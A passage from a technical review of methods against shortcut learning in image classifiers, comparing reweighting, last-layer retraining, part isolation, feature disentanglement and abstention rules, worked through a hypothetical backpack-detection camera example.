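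In another test, Liu and colleagues replaced every image in the error set with a random one from the same group. Worst-group accuracy barely changed, from 86.7% to 86.0%. That is plausible when every image in the group shows a bird, but in the backpack data the choice of images matters. If the first network relies on the campus, its error set contains all 1,000 rare cases, 600 of them hidden. If it has already learned the combined rule, the error set contains only the 600 hidden cases, so the second network is trained with extra weight only on images where the first had to guess and guessed wrong.

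The engineer can correct this by having annotators check visibility only in the error set, which has at most 1,000 images instead of 10,000, and removing the images where the attribute is hidden. If no images remain, that is a good sign that the first network hadn't learned a shortcut.

The method still needs cue labels in the validation set. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. But the labeled set can be small. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.9% when they chose the settings with a tenth of the validation images (119), and 76.0% with a twentieth. For backpacks, the engineer should choose the settings by accuracy on rare cases where the backpack is visible, instead of ordinary worst-group accuracy.

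### Retraining the last layer

Group DRO and JTT train the whole network to rely less on the cue, while last-layer retraining assumes that the network already has the right features. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tested this assumption on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations. A network trained without any rare cases scored 38.4% on its worst group, but 94% when the test images had a plain grey background. It had learned to recognise the birds, but the background had more influence on its predictions in the worst group.

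Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), has three steps:

1. Train a network in the standard way and freeze everything except the last layer.
2. Assemble a small set of images in which every group is equally large, preferably images the network hasn't trained on.
3. Compute the network's features for these images and fit a new last layer to them by logistic regression.

Fitting the new layer takes minutes. Kirichenko and colleagues found that held-out images work much better for this than reused training images. DFR can only reweight features that reach the last layer. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) points out that networks sometimes discard important attributes before that point, and reports significant gains from selecting features from all layers. Noise in the core feature can also degrade the features the network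 learns, a problem that Freeze then Train addresses.

For backpacks, the retraining set should contain only visible images, for example 250 from each of the four visible groups. Including hidden ones in their usual proportion would make 600 of 1,000 images uninformative. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features in its last layer, so logistic regression without a strong penalty could memorise even the uninformative images. DFR's success on Waterbirds also doesn't guarantee that a network learns good backpack features when 60% of its training images show neither a backpack nor a bare back. Every image in that experiment showed a bird, and the networks had already trained on ImageNet.

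### Suppressing one cue can strengthen another

The campus may not be the only cue. Students also carry textbooks, and a network that can no longer rely on lawns may rely on books instead. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduces the UrbanCars dataset to study this problem. The task is to tell city cars from country cars, and the two cues are the background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, each cue agrees with the label 95% of the time, independently of the other.

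The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each method loses when one or both cues are uncommon, compared with its accuracy on the training distribution:

| Method | Cue labels in training | Uncommon background | Uncommon object | Both uncommon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
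| Group DRO | both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| DFR | background | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| DFR | object | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
| JTT, first network trained for one epoch | none | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| JTT, first network trained for two epochs | none | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |

With labels for the background only, Group DRO cuts the loss from an uncommon background by almost three quarters but more than doubles the loss from an uncommon object. With labels for the object only, the opposite happens. DFR has the same problem to a lesser degree.

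JTT uses no cue labels in training, so its results depend on what the first network has learned when its training stops. After one epoch, its predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. The cue reflected in the error set therefore depends on when this training stops.

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* proposes Last Layer Ensemble, which trains a separate last layer for each kind of edited image, such as pictures with swapped backgrounds. Another small classifier estimates which kind of edit a new image resembles and weights the layers accordingly. The ensemble's accuracy fell by only 2.1 points for an uncommon background, 2.7 for an uncommon object and 5.9 for both. The method does not need cue labels for individual images, but the designer must know which kinds of cue to edit.

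The car is always in full view in UrbanCars, so these results concern learned shortcuts, not unavoidable errors. Dividing the groups by visibility as well would make them even smaller. If textbooks also agreed with the backpack label 90% of the time, independently of place and visibility, only 40 of the 10,000 images would show a back and have both place and textbooks disagree with the label.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

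Current papers still use the older methods as baselines. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), for example, compares its approach with Group DRO, JTT and DFR. Its benchmarks include Waterbirds and CelebA, as do those of *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026). When a dataset has both spurious cues and wrong labels, any method that uses loss to find rare cases can mistake mislabeled common cases for rare ones.

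#### Selecting images by how hard they are to learn

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) select a small part of the training data and train on it in the standard way. Their selection uses the idea that loss stays high for many epochs on images a network can only memorise. Since a single loss score mostly reflects the cue, they train two networks to score the cue and the attribute separately.

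The first network learns the cue. After every epoch, each image gets a new weight of e^(−loss/median loss), so an image with no loss counts fully and one with three times the median loss counts about 5%. This shifts training toward the common cases, where the network's loss is already low.

The second network learns what the first one can't predict. During its training, the program adds the logarithms of the first network's probabilities to the second network's scores before computing the loss. Suppose the first network predicts the label from the campus with 90% confidence. The 9,000 common cases then push the second network towards the campus with a force of 9,000 × 0.1 = 900, and the 1,000 rare cases push it away with a force of 1,000 × 0.9 = 900. These forces cancel out, but the visible images still push it towards the backpack with a force of 720.

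Each image has two scores, which are its average losses over the epochs for each of the two networks. Clustering the first network's scores identifies images without a strong cue, and the program selects as many of these as the budget allows. If any budget remains, it adds other images according to how hard their attribute was for the second network.

These are the worst-group accuracies in percent. The selected subset contains 10% of the training data:

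| Method | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, classes balanced | 81.2 | 56.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 58.7 | 74.1 | 71.3 |
| DFR | 92.1 | 74.2 | 75.2 | 77.5 |
| Random 10%, groups balanced | 92.7 | 71.7 | 70.1 | 84.0 |
| Selected 10% | 91.9 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 84.3 |

MetaShift contains photographs of cats and dogs with typical objects, such as beds and benches. The selection method's results are impressive given that it needs no cue labels. But a random subset with balanced groups did about as well on Waterbirds and UrbanCars-B, which suggests that much of the benefit on these datasets comes from balancing the groups rather than choosing particular images.

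The 10% budget suits Waterbirds. About 5% of its training images are rare cases, which would fill half of the subset if the clustering were perfect. In the backpack data, rare cases make up 10% of the images and would fill the whole subset. Everyone with a backpack would then be off campus and everyone without one on campus, so the network could learn the reversed shortcut. A budget of 20% would restore the balance, but 600 of the 1,000 rare cases would still be hidden.

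The second network's score might help remove images where the backpack is hidden, since a front view gives the network no backpack to learn from and its loss should stay high. Fazla and Hashemi use this score to choose among images with a strong cue, but they choose at random among the rare images without one. Applying the score to those images too is promising for hidden attributes, but the four benchmarks provide no evidence about this because their results don't separate images by visibility. A high score could also mean that a visible backpack has an unusual shape, and such images are worth keeping.

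#### Generative classifiers

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, change the training task. An ordinary classifier estimates the probability of a label given the image. A generative classifier learns how probable the image is under each label, then uses Bayes' rule to combine this with how common the label is. For images, they use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise added to a picture. At test time, they add noise to the image several times, have the model predict the noise under each label, and choose the label with the smallest error.

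The argument is that an ordinary classifier stops learning from an image once it can classify it confidently and correctly from the background, while a generative model still has to model the bird. On Waterbirds, the generative classifier scored 79.4% on the worst group, compared with 32.2% for standard training and 32.9% for JTT. On CelebA, it scored 69.4%, compared with 50.5% for standard training and 68.9% for a version of DFR with balanced classes.

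These scores aren't comparable with the 91.4% for Group DRO, because Li, Kumar and Pathak trained every network from scratch, without ImageNet pretraining, and chose all settings without group labels. That makes the comparison fair, but it puts JTT and DFR at a disadvantage, since they normally use cue labels for validation or retraining.

The method's advantage also depends on how reliable the core feature is. A simulation compared linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative method, with logistic regression. When the core feature varied little within each class, the generative method put almost no weight on the cue. When the core feature's standard deviation was four times as large, the generative method did worse than logistic regression on both the training distribution and rare cases.

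A hidden attribute is a very unreliable feature in this sense. If the backpack is coded as 1 when visibly present, −1 when visibly absent and 0 when hidden, its average among carriers is 0.4 and its variance is 0.24. The campus has an average of 0.8 and a variance of 0.36. Linear discriminant analysis weights independent features by average divided by variance, which gives 1.7 for the backpack and 2.2 for the campus. The classifier would therefore follow the campus whenever the two disagree, and would misclassify all 400 visible rare cases.

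A diffusion model is far more flexible and could represent rear and front views separately. If it learned the training distribution perfectly, it would arrive at the combined rule through Bayes' rule. It is unknown whether a real diffusion model would come close to this when most images hide the attribute, because the benchmarks don't test it. The computation is also a serious obstacle for a street camera, since every image needs many passes through a large network for each possible label. Li, Kumar and Pathak themselves call it "impractically high" at present.

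## Restricting which regions and features a prediction may use

Some remedies change the model so that a prediction can use only certain image regions or internal features, whereas reweighting or editing the data leaves the network free to use anything in the picture. For example, an engineer might allow the backpack prediction to depend only on the person's torso. The amount of protection this gives depends on where in the network the restriction applies.

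### Why a feature taken at the wing also describes the head

A vision transformer represents each patch of an image by a vector, called a token. In every layer, each token *hᵢ* takes in a weighted sum of all the tokens. In simplified form:

*hᵢ* ← *hᵢ* + Σⱼ *aᵢⱼVhⱼ*

The attention weights *aᵢⱼ* add up to 1, and *V* is a learned matrix. After one layer, a token at a bird's wing may contain information from the head, and each further layer mixes in more.

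The usual way to describe a part of an object is to run the whole image through the network and then average the tokens that lie on that part, which Aniraj and colleagues call *late masking*. By then the network has mixed information between tokens, so the tokens on a bird's wing may describe the whole bird, even though a map of the tokens used would show only the wing. This is called *intra-object leakage*. *Early masking* applies the mask before any mixing happens. Each part gets its own copy of the network's summary token, and in every layer this token and the part's patches can exchange information only with each other.

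### Two scores for leakage

The first score, *part specificity* (PS), suits attributes that always belong to the same part, such as bill shape. The test trains a linear classifier on the features of each part *k* and measures how well it predicts the attributes of part *g*. The measure is mean average precision (mAP), which is 1 if every image with an attribute ranks above every image without it. The specificity of part *g* is

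PS_*g* = (average mAP_*g* from matching parts) − (average mAP_*g* from all other parts)

and PS is the average over all *g*. If leg features predict leg attributes with an mAP of 0.40 and the other parts' features manage 0.38, the specificity for legs is 0.02.

Leakage is only one possible reason for a low score. Birds with black heads often have black wings, so the pixels of the head really do predict the colour of the wing. Early masking rules out mixing between parts, so comparing the two kinds of masking separates leakage from real correlation. Aniraj and colleagues ran this comparison on several pretrained networks:

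| Network | Birds (CUB), late | Birds, early | Faces (CelebA), late | Faces, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |
| CLIPpy | 0.027 | 0.057 | 0.037 | 0.261 |

Early masking raised the score for every network that allowed the comparison, although MAE's score on birds barely changed. Training methods designed to keep features local helped only a little. The best late-masking scores were 0.047 on birds (SelfPatch) and 0.094 on faces (SAM, a network trained to outline objects).

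The bird scores stay low, at 0.070, even with early masking. A bird's other parts still predict an attribute almost as well as the correct part does, without any leakage. Isolation therefore can't stop a classifier from using the head to predict the legs, though it does keep information about the head out of the features for the legs.

The second score, *most predictive part overlap* (MPPO), suits findings that can appear in different places, as in a chest X-ray. It takes the part *k*\* whose features give the highest output for finding *a*, and checks whether that part touches the region a radiologist outlined:

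MPPO_*a* = (images with *a* in which *k*\* overlaps the outline) / (all images with *a*)

On CheXpert images with such outlines, early masking raised the average from 0.49 to 0.57 for DINOv3 and from 0.53 to 0.62 for RAD-DINO, a network pretrained on chest X-rays. RAD-DINO's score rose from 0.40 to 0.90 for pneumothorax but fell from 0.43 to 0.36 for lung lesions. All the pneumothorax scores are multiples of 0.1, which suggests they come from about ten images.

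### A transformer in two stages

These tests used ready-made part masks. Aniraj and colleagues also built a model that learns the parts and the attributes together. In the first stage, a frozen transformer processes the whole image, and a small added module assigns each patch to a part or to the background. A second transformer then processes every part in isolation. Each part *k* produces a score *S* for each attribute *c*, and the model combines them as

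*ŷ_c* = Σₖ *W_ck* *S_ck*, with *W_ck* = e^(*S_ck*) / Σⱼ e^(*S_cj*)

so the part with the highest score counts most.

The masks can take three forms. Soft masks use the assignment probabilities, which lets some information cross between parts. Hard masks assign each patch to exactly one part, but then the second stage gets no training signal from patches outside a part, so it can't train the first stage to enlarge that part. The *straight-through* version makes its predictions with hard masks and computes the training signal as if they were soft.

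The next table includes the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which measures how well the discovered parts match annotated ones (100 is a perfect match and 0 is chance):

| Model | Birds, PS | Birds, ARI | Faces, PS | Faces, ARI | X-rays, MPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 0.035 | 50.3 | 0.017 | 49.5 | 0.58 |
| Two stages, soft | 0.046 | 42.0 | 0.167 | 69.4 | 0.28 |
| Two stages, hard | 0.052 | 71.0 | 0.163 | 80.3 | 0.56 |
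| Two stages, straight-through | 0.056 | 73.9 | 0.167 | 97.5 | 0.76 |

The rise from 0.58 to 0.76 on X-rays is at least partly due to the size of the masks, though Aniraj and colleagues attribute it to strict isolation. Hard masks isolate the parts just as strictly and score 0.56. The straight-through masks grew to cover both lungs, while the other versions often covered only the left lung. Any overlap with the outline counts, so larger masks score better whether or not the prediction has a better basis.

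Isolation also costs accuracy. The last row adds the scores of both stages:

| Prediction from | Birds, mAP (%) | Faces, mAP (%) | X-rays, AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model with only the first stage | 34.7 | 72.0 | 87.6 |
| Isolated second stage | 34.2 | 63.5 | 81.0 |
| Both stages added | 36.3 | 73.9 | 88.4 |

Combining the two stages recovers the loss, but the prediction then depends on the whole image again. No single output has both the AUC of 88.4% and the guarantee that each score comes from an isolated part. The comparison may also understate the loss from isolating parts, since the second-stage transformer is trained on the task while the single-stage model's transformer stays frozen. The two-stage model processes 143 images per second instead of 310.

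Some of the 8.5 points lost on faces may come from images where the attribute is hidden, rather than from removing shortcuts in images where it is visible. If hair covers a person's ears, the ear region can't show whether they wear earrings, but the rest of the face allows a guess. Isolation also prevents that guess. The published scores don't separate visible from hidden attributes, so the size of this effect is unknown.

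### Classifiers built from isolated parts

Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, measure how much existing part-based classifiers depend on leakage. These classifiers name a class, such as a bird species, and justify it by pointing to parts of the image. The test encodes each of those parts in isolation, first with the trained weights unchanged and then after retraining the network's last layers. These are accuracies on CUB in percent:

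| Classifier | Original | Isolated, unchanged | Isolated, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 |
| SOP | 80.5 | 75.5 | 87.9 |

SOP loses least because it already encodes groups of features separately. The middle column probably exaggerates how dependent the other models are, because an isolated part is an unfamiliar input, like a photograph with a grey patch over the backpack. Retraining removes that problem but adds another, because it also adapts the network to the task. On aircraft photographs, PDiscoFormer improved from 50.6% to 84.7% after isolation and retraining, which isolation alone can't explain.

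Their own classifier, IsoPartFormer, gives a better estimate of how much isolation lowers accuracy, because they also trained a version with full attention. Isolation lowered accuracy by between 0.7 and 3.2 percentage points on birds, aircraft and cars, across two network sizes. On CUB, the larger network's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.9%.

IsoPartFormer divides the object into six parts and encodes each from its own patches. It also shifts the position information so that every part appears centred, which hides where in the image it was. The score for class *c* is

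*z_c* = Σₖ *s wₖ*(cos(*fₖ*, *P_ck*) − 1) + Σ₍ᵤ,ᵥ₎ (*s*′/|*E*|)(cos(*fᵤᵥ*, *Q_c,uv*) − 1)

Here *fₖ* describes part *k*, and *P_ck* is a learned prototype of that part for the class. The second sum does the same for each of the |*E*| pairs of parts. The scales *s* and *s*′ are learned. The weight *wₖ* is the part's share of the object's visible area, so a part that is out of view contributes nothing.

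The pairs restore some of the information lost by isolating the parts. A pair's term can use a combination that isn't visible in either part alone, and the explanation attributes that term's contribution to the pair. With the rest of the network frozen, adding the pairs raised accuracy by 0.8 points overall and by 2.9 points on the quarter of test images where individual parts were most ambiguous.

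Tomczyk and colleagues also checked the explanations by removing parts from the image. IsoPartFormer's reported contribution for each part had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the effect of removing that part, compared with at most 0.34 for the older classifiers. When they painted over a part with the image's mean colour, IsoPartFormer kept 5.9% of the evidence credited to that part, while ProtoPNet kept 83.7%.

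An explanation can correctly identify the parts a prediction relied on even when those parts are the wrong evidence. Training also rewards the model for predicting the class from each part alone. This makes sense for birds, where a head can be enough to identify the species. In a backpack classifier, it would reward the model for predicting a backpack from the shoes. The explanation would correctly attribute the prediction to the shoes, but the model would still be using a shortcut. Anyone adapting the method to backpacks would have to drop this reward for parts that can't show one.

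### Separating a category from its usual companion

Other methods restrict features instead of regions. In *Don’t Judge an Object by Its Context* (2020), Singh, Mahajan and colleagues studied objects that usually appear together. COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday photographs, has 2,209 images of skis with a person but only 29 of skis without one. To find the most affected pairs, they divided the average predicted probability of an object *b* when its companion *c* is present by the average when *c* is absent.

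This ratio can mislead when the attribute is sometimes hidden. For backpack carriers, the cue rule, which uses only the background, gives 0.9 on campus and 0.1 elsewhere, a ratio of 9. The combined rule, which uses the backpack when it is visible and the background when it is not, averages 0.94 on campus and 0.46 elsewhere, a ratio of about 2. The combined rule therefore looks biased, although it makes no avoidable errors and its ratio is 1 on images where the backpack is visible.

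Their first remedy reduces the overlap between the two categories' class activation maps, which are heatmaps of the regions that support each category:

*L* = λ₁ Σ CAM(*b*) ⊙ CAM(*c*) + λ₂ Σ (|CAM_pre(*b*) − CAM(*b*)| + |CAM_pre(*c*) − CAM(*c*)|) + *L*_class

The first sum multiplies the maps location by location. The second sum keeps them close to those of a previously trained network, because the overlap would also shrink if both maps drifted away from their objects. *L*_class is the ordinary classification loss.

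The second remedy, feature splitting, divides the feature vector into halves *x*ₒ and *x*ₛ. The network trains on both halves when the object appears with its companion. When the object appears alone, training replaces *x*ₛ with its recent average and updates only the weights for *x*ₒ, so *x*ₒ has to represent the object without its companion. These rare images also count more in training, by a factor of √(number with companion / number without), which would be about 8.7 for skis. At test time, the classifier uses both halves for every image.

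These are the mAP scores in percent on the 20 most affected pairs in COCO-Stuff:

| Method | Object without companion | Object with companion |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 24.5 | 66.2 |
| Rare images weighted 10 times | 30.4 | 60.8 |
| Less overlap between maps | 26.4 | 64.9 |
| Feature splitting | 28.8 | 66.0 |

Reweighting helps most on the rare cases but lowers the score on the common ones by more than five points. Feature splitting gets most of that benefit with almost no loss on the common cases. It also transferred to UnRel, a set of photographs of objects in unusual situations, where it raised the score from 42.0 to 52.1, though on only three categories. For clothing attributes without their usual companion, recall among the top three guesses rose from 4.9% to 9.2%, which is still very low.

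Singh and colleagues keep context available because it helps when an object is partly covered or seen from a bad angle. In the backpack example, this makes feature splitting closer to the combined rule than to the attribute rule. They didn't apply the overlap method to attributes, which often have no clear location. They also warn that the method may fail for pairs that overlap, such as a person and a shirt.

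### Making attributes independent of each other

Zhou and colleagues went further in 2023 and tried to discard the correlations between pedestrian attributes altogether. Their network splits its feature vector into a sum of components, *f* = *f*¹ + … + *f*ᶜ, one for each attribute. The aim is that the component for attribute *s* contains no information about any other attribute *k*:

*I*(*yᵏ*; *fˢ*) = 0 for all *k* ≠ *s*

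*I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Training pursues this indirectly. It replaces the other attributes' components *fˡ* with altered versions *f̃ˡ*, mixed with components from random people, and requires the prediction for *s* to stay correct:

*L* = −Σᵢ Σₛ log *P̂*(*yᵢˢ* | *fᵢˢ* + Σ_(*l*≠*s*) *f̃ᵢˡ*)

A version that needs less computation mixes all the components at once, using a different partner and mixing weight for each attribute, and mixes the labels in the same proportions.

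Taken literally, the aim is impossible on the training data, because if *fˢ* reveals attribute *s*, it also carries whatever *s* reveals about *k*. For two attributes that are each present in half the images and agree in 90% of them, this information is at least ln 2 − H(0.9), or 0.37 nats. The method works around the problem by training on combinations of features from different people, in which the attributes are less correlated. Some correlation remains in the version that needs less computation. With mixing weights drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the covariance between two mixed labels falls to a quarter and their variances to two thirds, so the correlation falls to three eighths of its original value, for example from 0.8 to 0.3.

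Testing on the same people would reward a network for memorising these correlations. In the standard splits, 57.7% of the people in PETA's test set and 31.5% of those in RAP's also appear in the training set. Zhou and colleagues therefore also used versions without such overlap, PETAzs and RAPzs. The scores average accuracy on present and absent labels, in percent, for a ResNet-50:

| Test set | Standard training | Separated attributes |
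|---|---|---|
| PETA | 84.4 | 86.4 |
| PETAzs, new people | 71.6 | 74.4 |
| RAP | 80.3 | 83.3 |
| RAPzs, new people | 72.3 | 76.7 |
| PA100k | 80.4 | 84.5 |

The gains are larger on new people, as expected if the method removes correlations specific to the training set. But its score is still 12 points lower on PETAzs than on PETA, so attribute correlations explain only a small part of the difficulty with new people. On PA100k, the method mainly improved predictions of very rare or very common attributes, and the F1 score, which measures how well the predicted attributes match each person's labels, hardly changed (87.05% before, 87.01% after).

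### Disentanglement compared with rebalancing

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compares several methods for separating features against simple rebalancing, which repeats images from rare groups until all groups are equally common. The three tasks each had a shortcut cue: line thickness for classifying handwritten digits, the patient's sex for detecting pleural effusion on CheXpert, and an artificial image filter for detecting drusen, which are deposits in the eye. The cue agreed with the label in 95% of training images.

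Most of the methods split the features into *z*₁ for the diagnosis and *z*₂ for the cue, and minimise

*L* = ½(*L*_diagnosis(*z*₁) + *L*_cue(*z*₂)) + λ*D*(*z*₁, *z*₂)

where *D* is meant to measure the dependence between the halves. One choice is distance correlation, which compares how far apart pairs of images are in *z*₁ and in *z*₂, and is zero only if the two are independent. Another is mutual information, estimated by an extra network. The adversarial method instead uses a single set of features and changes it until a second classifier can no longer recover the cue.

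The table shows AUC in percent on test sets with the correlation reversed, so that the cue pointed to the wrong answer 95% of the time. The last column gives the accuracy of predicting the patient's sex from *z*₁ (from the shared features for the adversarial method), where 50% would mean complete separation:

| Method | Digits | X-rays | Eye scans | Sex recovered, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 88 | 46 | 74 | 85 |
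| Rebalancing | 97 | 84 | 90 | 67 |
| Adversarial | 96 | 64 | 93 | 69 |
| Distance correlation | 92 | 49 | 88 | 76 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 98 | 85 | 98 | 54 |
| Mutual information | 98 | 85 | 97 | 52 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 91 | 49 | 82 | 82 |

On X-rays, rebalancing alone accounts for nearly all of the improvement in AUC. Distance correlation adds one point, which is well within the 4-to-5-point spread between training runs. The case for separating features therefore depends on the eye scans and the last column. The last column matters because a network that still encodes the patient's sex could come to rely on it again after further training.

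Distance correlation may do so poorly by itself because its two goals conflict. If the diagnosis and the cue agree in 95% of the images, halves that represent them accurately can't be independent. Rebalancing removes this conflict by removing the correlation from the training data. Mutual information did well without rebalancing, so the conflict doesn't always prevent good results, but training with it on the X-rays took 52 minutes, compared with 3 for distance correlation with rebalancing.

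A more basic problem with maximum mean discrepancy is that it measures whether two sets of values have the same distribution, not whether they are independent. If *z*₂ were an exact copy of *z*₁, the discrepancy would be about zero even though the halves were completely dependent. Müller and Berens suggest that the measure is sensitive to how the features are distributed, but a penalty that is near zero for exact copies can't be expected to separate the halves.

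The benefit also depended on how strongly the cue correlated with the label. On the digits, no method did much better than standard training until the two agreed more than 85% of the time. Each experiment involved one known cue, and Müller and Berens caution that a network may switch to another cue when it can no longer use the first.

### When the permitted region is empty

All these methods assume that the attribute's own region or features can predict the label. This assumption fails when the region is hidden but the label is still "present".

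If the backpack classifier may use only an isolated torso, its best output is 50% on front views where nothing on the chest distinguishes carriers from others. A large network can still learn from noise by memorising individual coats, which lowers its training loss.

The classifier can also learn a proxy inside the permitted region. If 70% of backpack carriers and 30% of other people wear a university sweatshirt, the isolated torso predicts the label with 70% accuracy on front views. The sweatshirt is also visible from behind, so it competes with the backpack as a predictor, just as the campus did.

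A model can also get around the restriction by predicting a bird's attribute from a different body part. The model of Aniraj and colleagues can take each attribute's score from whichever part scores highest. If a bird is still labeled "red legs" when its legs are hidden, that part may well be the head. In the CUB audit by Saralajew and colleagues, local networks also used the head to predict attributes of other parts.

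*Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) blocks this route by tying each attribute to its named part, so that a throat-colour score can't come from a patch on the wing. The 19 attributes for overall size and shape use the whole bird instead. But the model uses deep features from DINOv3, which leak between parts, so a patch at the throat may still carry information about the wing. Combining fixed parts with early masking would close both routes. When a leg is hidden, however, the network would then see only whatever covers it, such as a branch or reeds. If a red-legged species often perches in reeds, the network could learn to treat reeds as evidence for red legs.

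Feature splitting has a similar problem. It uses the 500 images of backpack carriers off campus to train *x*ₒ to represent a backpack without its usual background, and each is weighted √(4,500/500) = 3 times as heavily. But in 300 of them the person faces the camera and the backpack is hidden. The overlap penalty can push the backpack's map off the lawn, but on a front view the map can only move to the face or coat.

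### Which labels each method needs

The methods need different information about hidden images:

| Method | Labels beyond the attribute itself | Treatment of hidden images |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated parts, to report an attribute | Whether the part is visible | "Not visible", or leave them out of the loss |
| Isolated parts, to name a species | None | Keep the species label if other parts can identify the bird |
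| Less overlap between maps | The companion category | Leave them out of the overlap penalty |
| Feature splitting | The companion category | Use only visible images to train *x*ₒ alone; others may keep object-level labels |
| Separated attributes | Every cue, as an attribute of its own | Leave them out of the loss for the hidden attribute |
| Disentanglement with rebalancing | The cue | Rebalance the visible images separately |

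An isolated part could also learn from image-level yes/no labels, but its output would then indicate only whether a backpack is in view.

Separating attributes can't remove a cue that nobody has labeled, so Zhou and colleagues' method would need the campus as an additional attribute.

### When one part is good evidence about another

Some correlations between attributes are worth keeping because they hold wherever the images were taken. The three age groups in PA100k, for example, are mutually exclusive by definition, so a high score for one is evidence against the others. Zhou and colleagues trained the attributes separately and then reported only the age group with the highest score. This changed accuracy by no more than 0.01 percentage points and prevented the output from containing two age groups.

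A shoulder strap seen from the front is also legitimate evidence, because it is part of the backpack. A model restricted too tightly to the person's back would ignore it. The sweatshirt's correlation with backpacks depends on who walks past the camera, so it can change with the location or the time of year.

If a user only wants a description of the species, a classifier can reasonably infer red legs from a distinctive head when a branch hides the legs. But the head should never outweigh visible legs, because the two would disagree when the bird is unusual.

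## Choosing an answer when the attribute cannot be seen

Even a well-trained backpack classifier will be given images of people facing the camera, and it has to output something for them. It can infer the answer from the campus, report a probability, abstain, or request another view. The best choice depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be and on whether the campus still predicts backpacks at the camera's current location.

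### What the cue is worth

Take the combined rule, which uses the backpack where it is visible and the background elsewhere. If the attribute is visible in 40% of the images and the background agrees with the label in a share *p*, the rule's accuracy is 0.4 + 0.6*p*:

| Agreement of background and label | Guess from the background | Guess at random | Answer only visible images |
|---|---|---|---|
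| 90%, as in training | 94% | 70% | 100%, on 40% of images |
| 50% | 70% | 70% | 100%, on 40% of images |
| 20% | 52% | 70% | 100%, on 40% of images |

There is a strong reason to use the background cue as long as the camera stays in place. Random guessing mislabels 3,000 of the 6,000 images in which the attribute is hidden, while using the background mislabels only 600. An engineer who discards the cue loses 24 percentage points of overall accuracy to guard against a camera change that may never happen.

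One objection to it is that all 600 errors fall on rare cases, and repeatedly on the same people. A courier who walks towards the street camera with a backpack every morning gets a wrong "no" every morning. Ten more pictures from the front would repeat the mistake ten times, whereas random errors would average out. The other objection, shown in the last row of the table, is that the cue is worse than a coin toss once agreement drops below 50%. At 20% agreement, it produces 4,800 wrong answers on the hidden images.

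### When abstaining costs less

Let a wrong answer cost 1 and an abstention cost *c*. If the probability of a backpack given the image is *q*, the better of the two answers is wrong with probability min(*q*, 1 − *q*), which is also its expected cost. The classifier should therefore abstain when

min(*q*, 1 − *q*) > *c*

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, credit Chow with early work on optimal abstention rules in 1970.

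Suppose the penalty for abstaining, *c*, is 0.2. For a front view on campus, *q* = 0.9 under the training distribution, so guessing "yes" has an expected error of 0.1 and is better than abstaining. If agreement falls to 50% or 20% and the classifier keeps guessing "yes", the expected error rises to 0.5 or 0.8. Abstaining can be the better choice even when the engineer isn't sure that agreement has fallen. If agreement has dropped to 20% with probability *s* and is otherwise still 90%, the expected error of guessing is 0.1 + 0.7*s*, which exceeds 0.2 when *s* is above 1/7.

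Misses and false alarms rarely cost the same. With a cost of *m* for a miss and *f* for a false alarm, "no" costs *qm* and "yes" costs (1 − *q*)*f*, so the classifier should abstain when

*c*/*m* < *q* < 1 − *c*/*f*

For *m* = 5, *f* = 1 and *c* = 0.3, the classifier abstains when the probability is between 0.06 and 0.70. It would then answer "yes" for front views on campus but abstain on front views elsewhere, where a 10% chance of such a serious miss is too high. Missing an untreated pneumothorax is closer to this case than to the one where misses and false alarms are equally bad.

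Another view is worth requesting when *k* < *re*, where *k* is the penalty for the request, *r* is the probability that the new view shows the person's back, and *e* is the penalty for the best alternative. If the alternative is to abstain, with a penalty of 0.2, the request is justified at a penalty of up to 0.08 for a camera at a random angle (*r* = 0.4) and up to 0.2 for one directly opposite. Both limits halve if the alternative is a guess with a penalty of only 0.1. The reason codes in Tripathi's benchmark can help choose the request, since a blocked view calls for a new angle and a distant object calls for a closer shot.

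The errors of whoever decides next must also count against abstaining. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) models this step by having the person decide without the model's prediction whenever the model abstains. A guard who looks at the same front view may well guess from the campus too.

### Probabilities after a move

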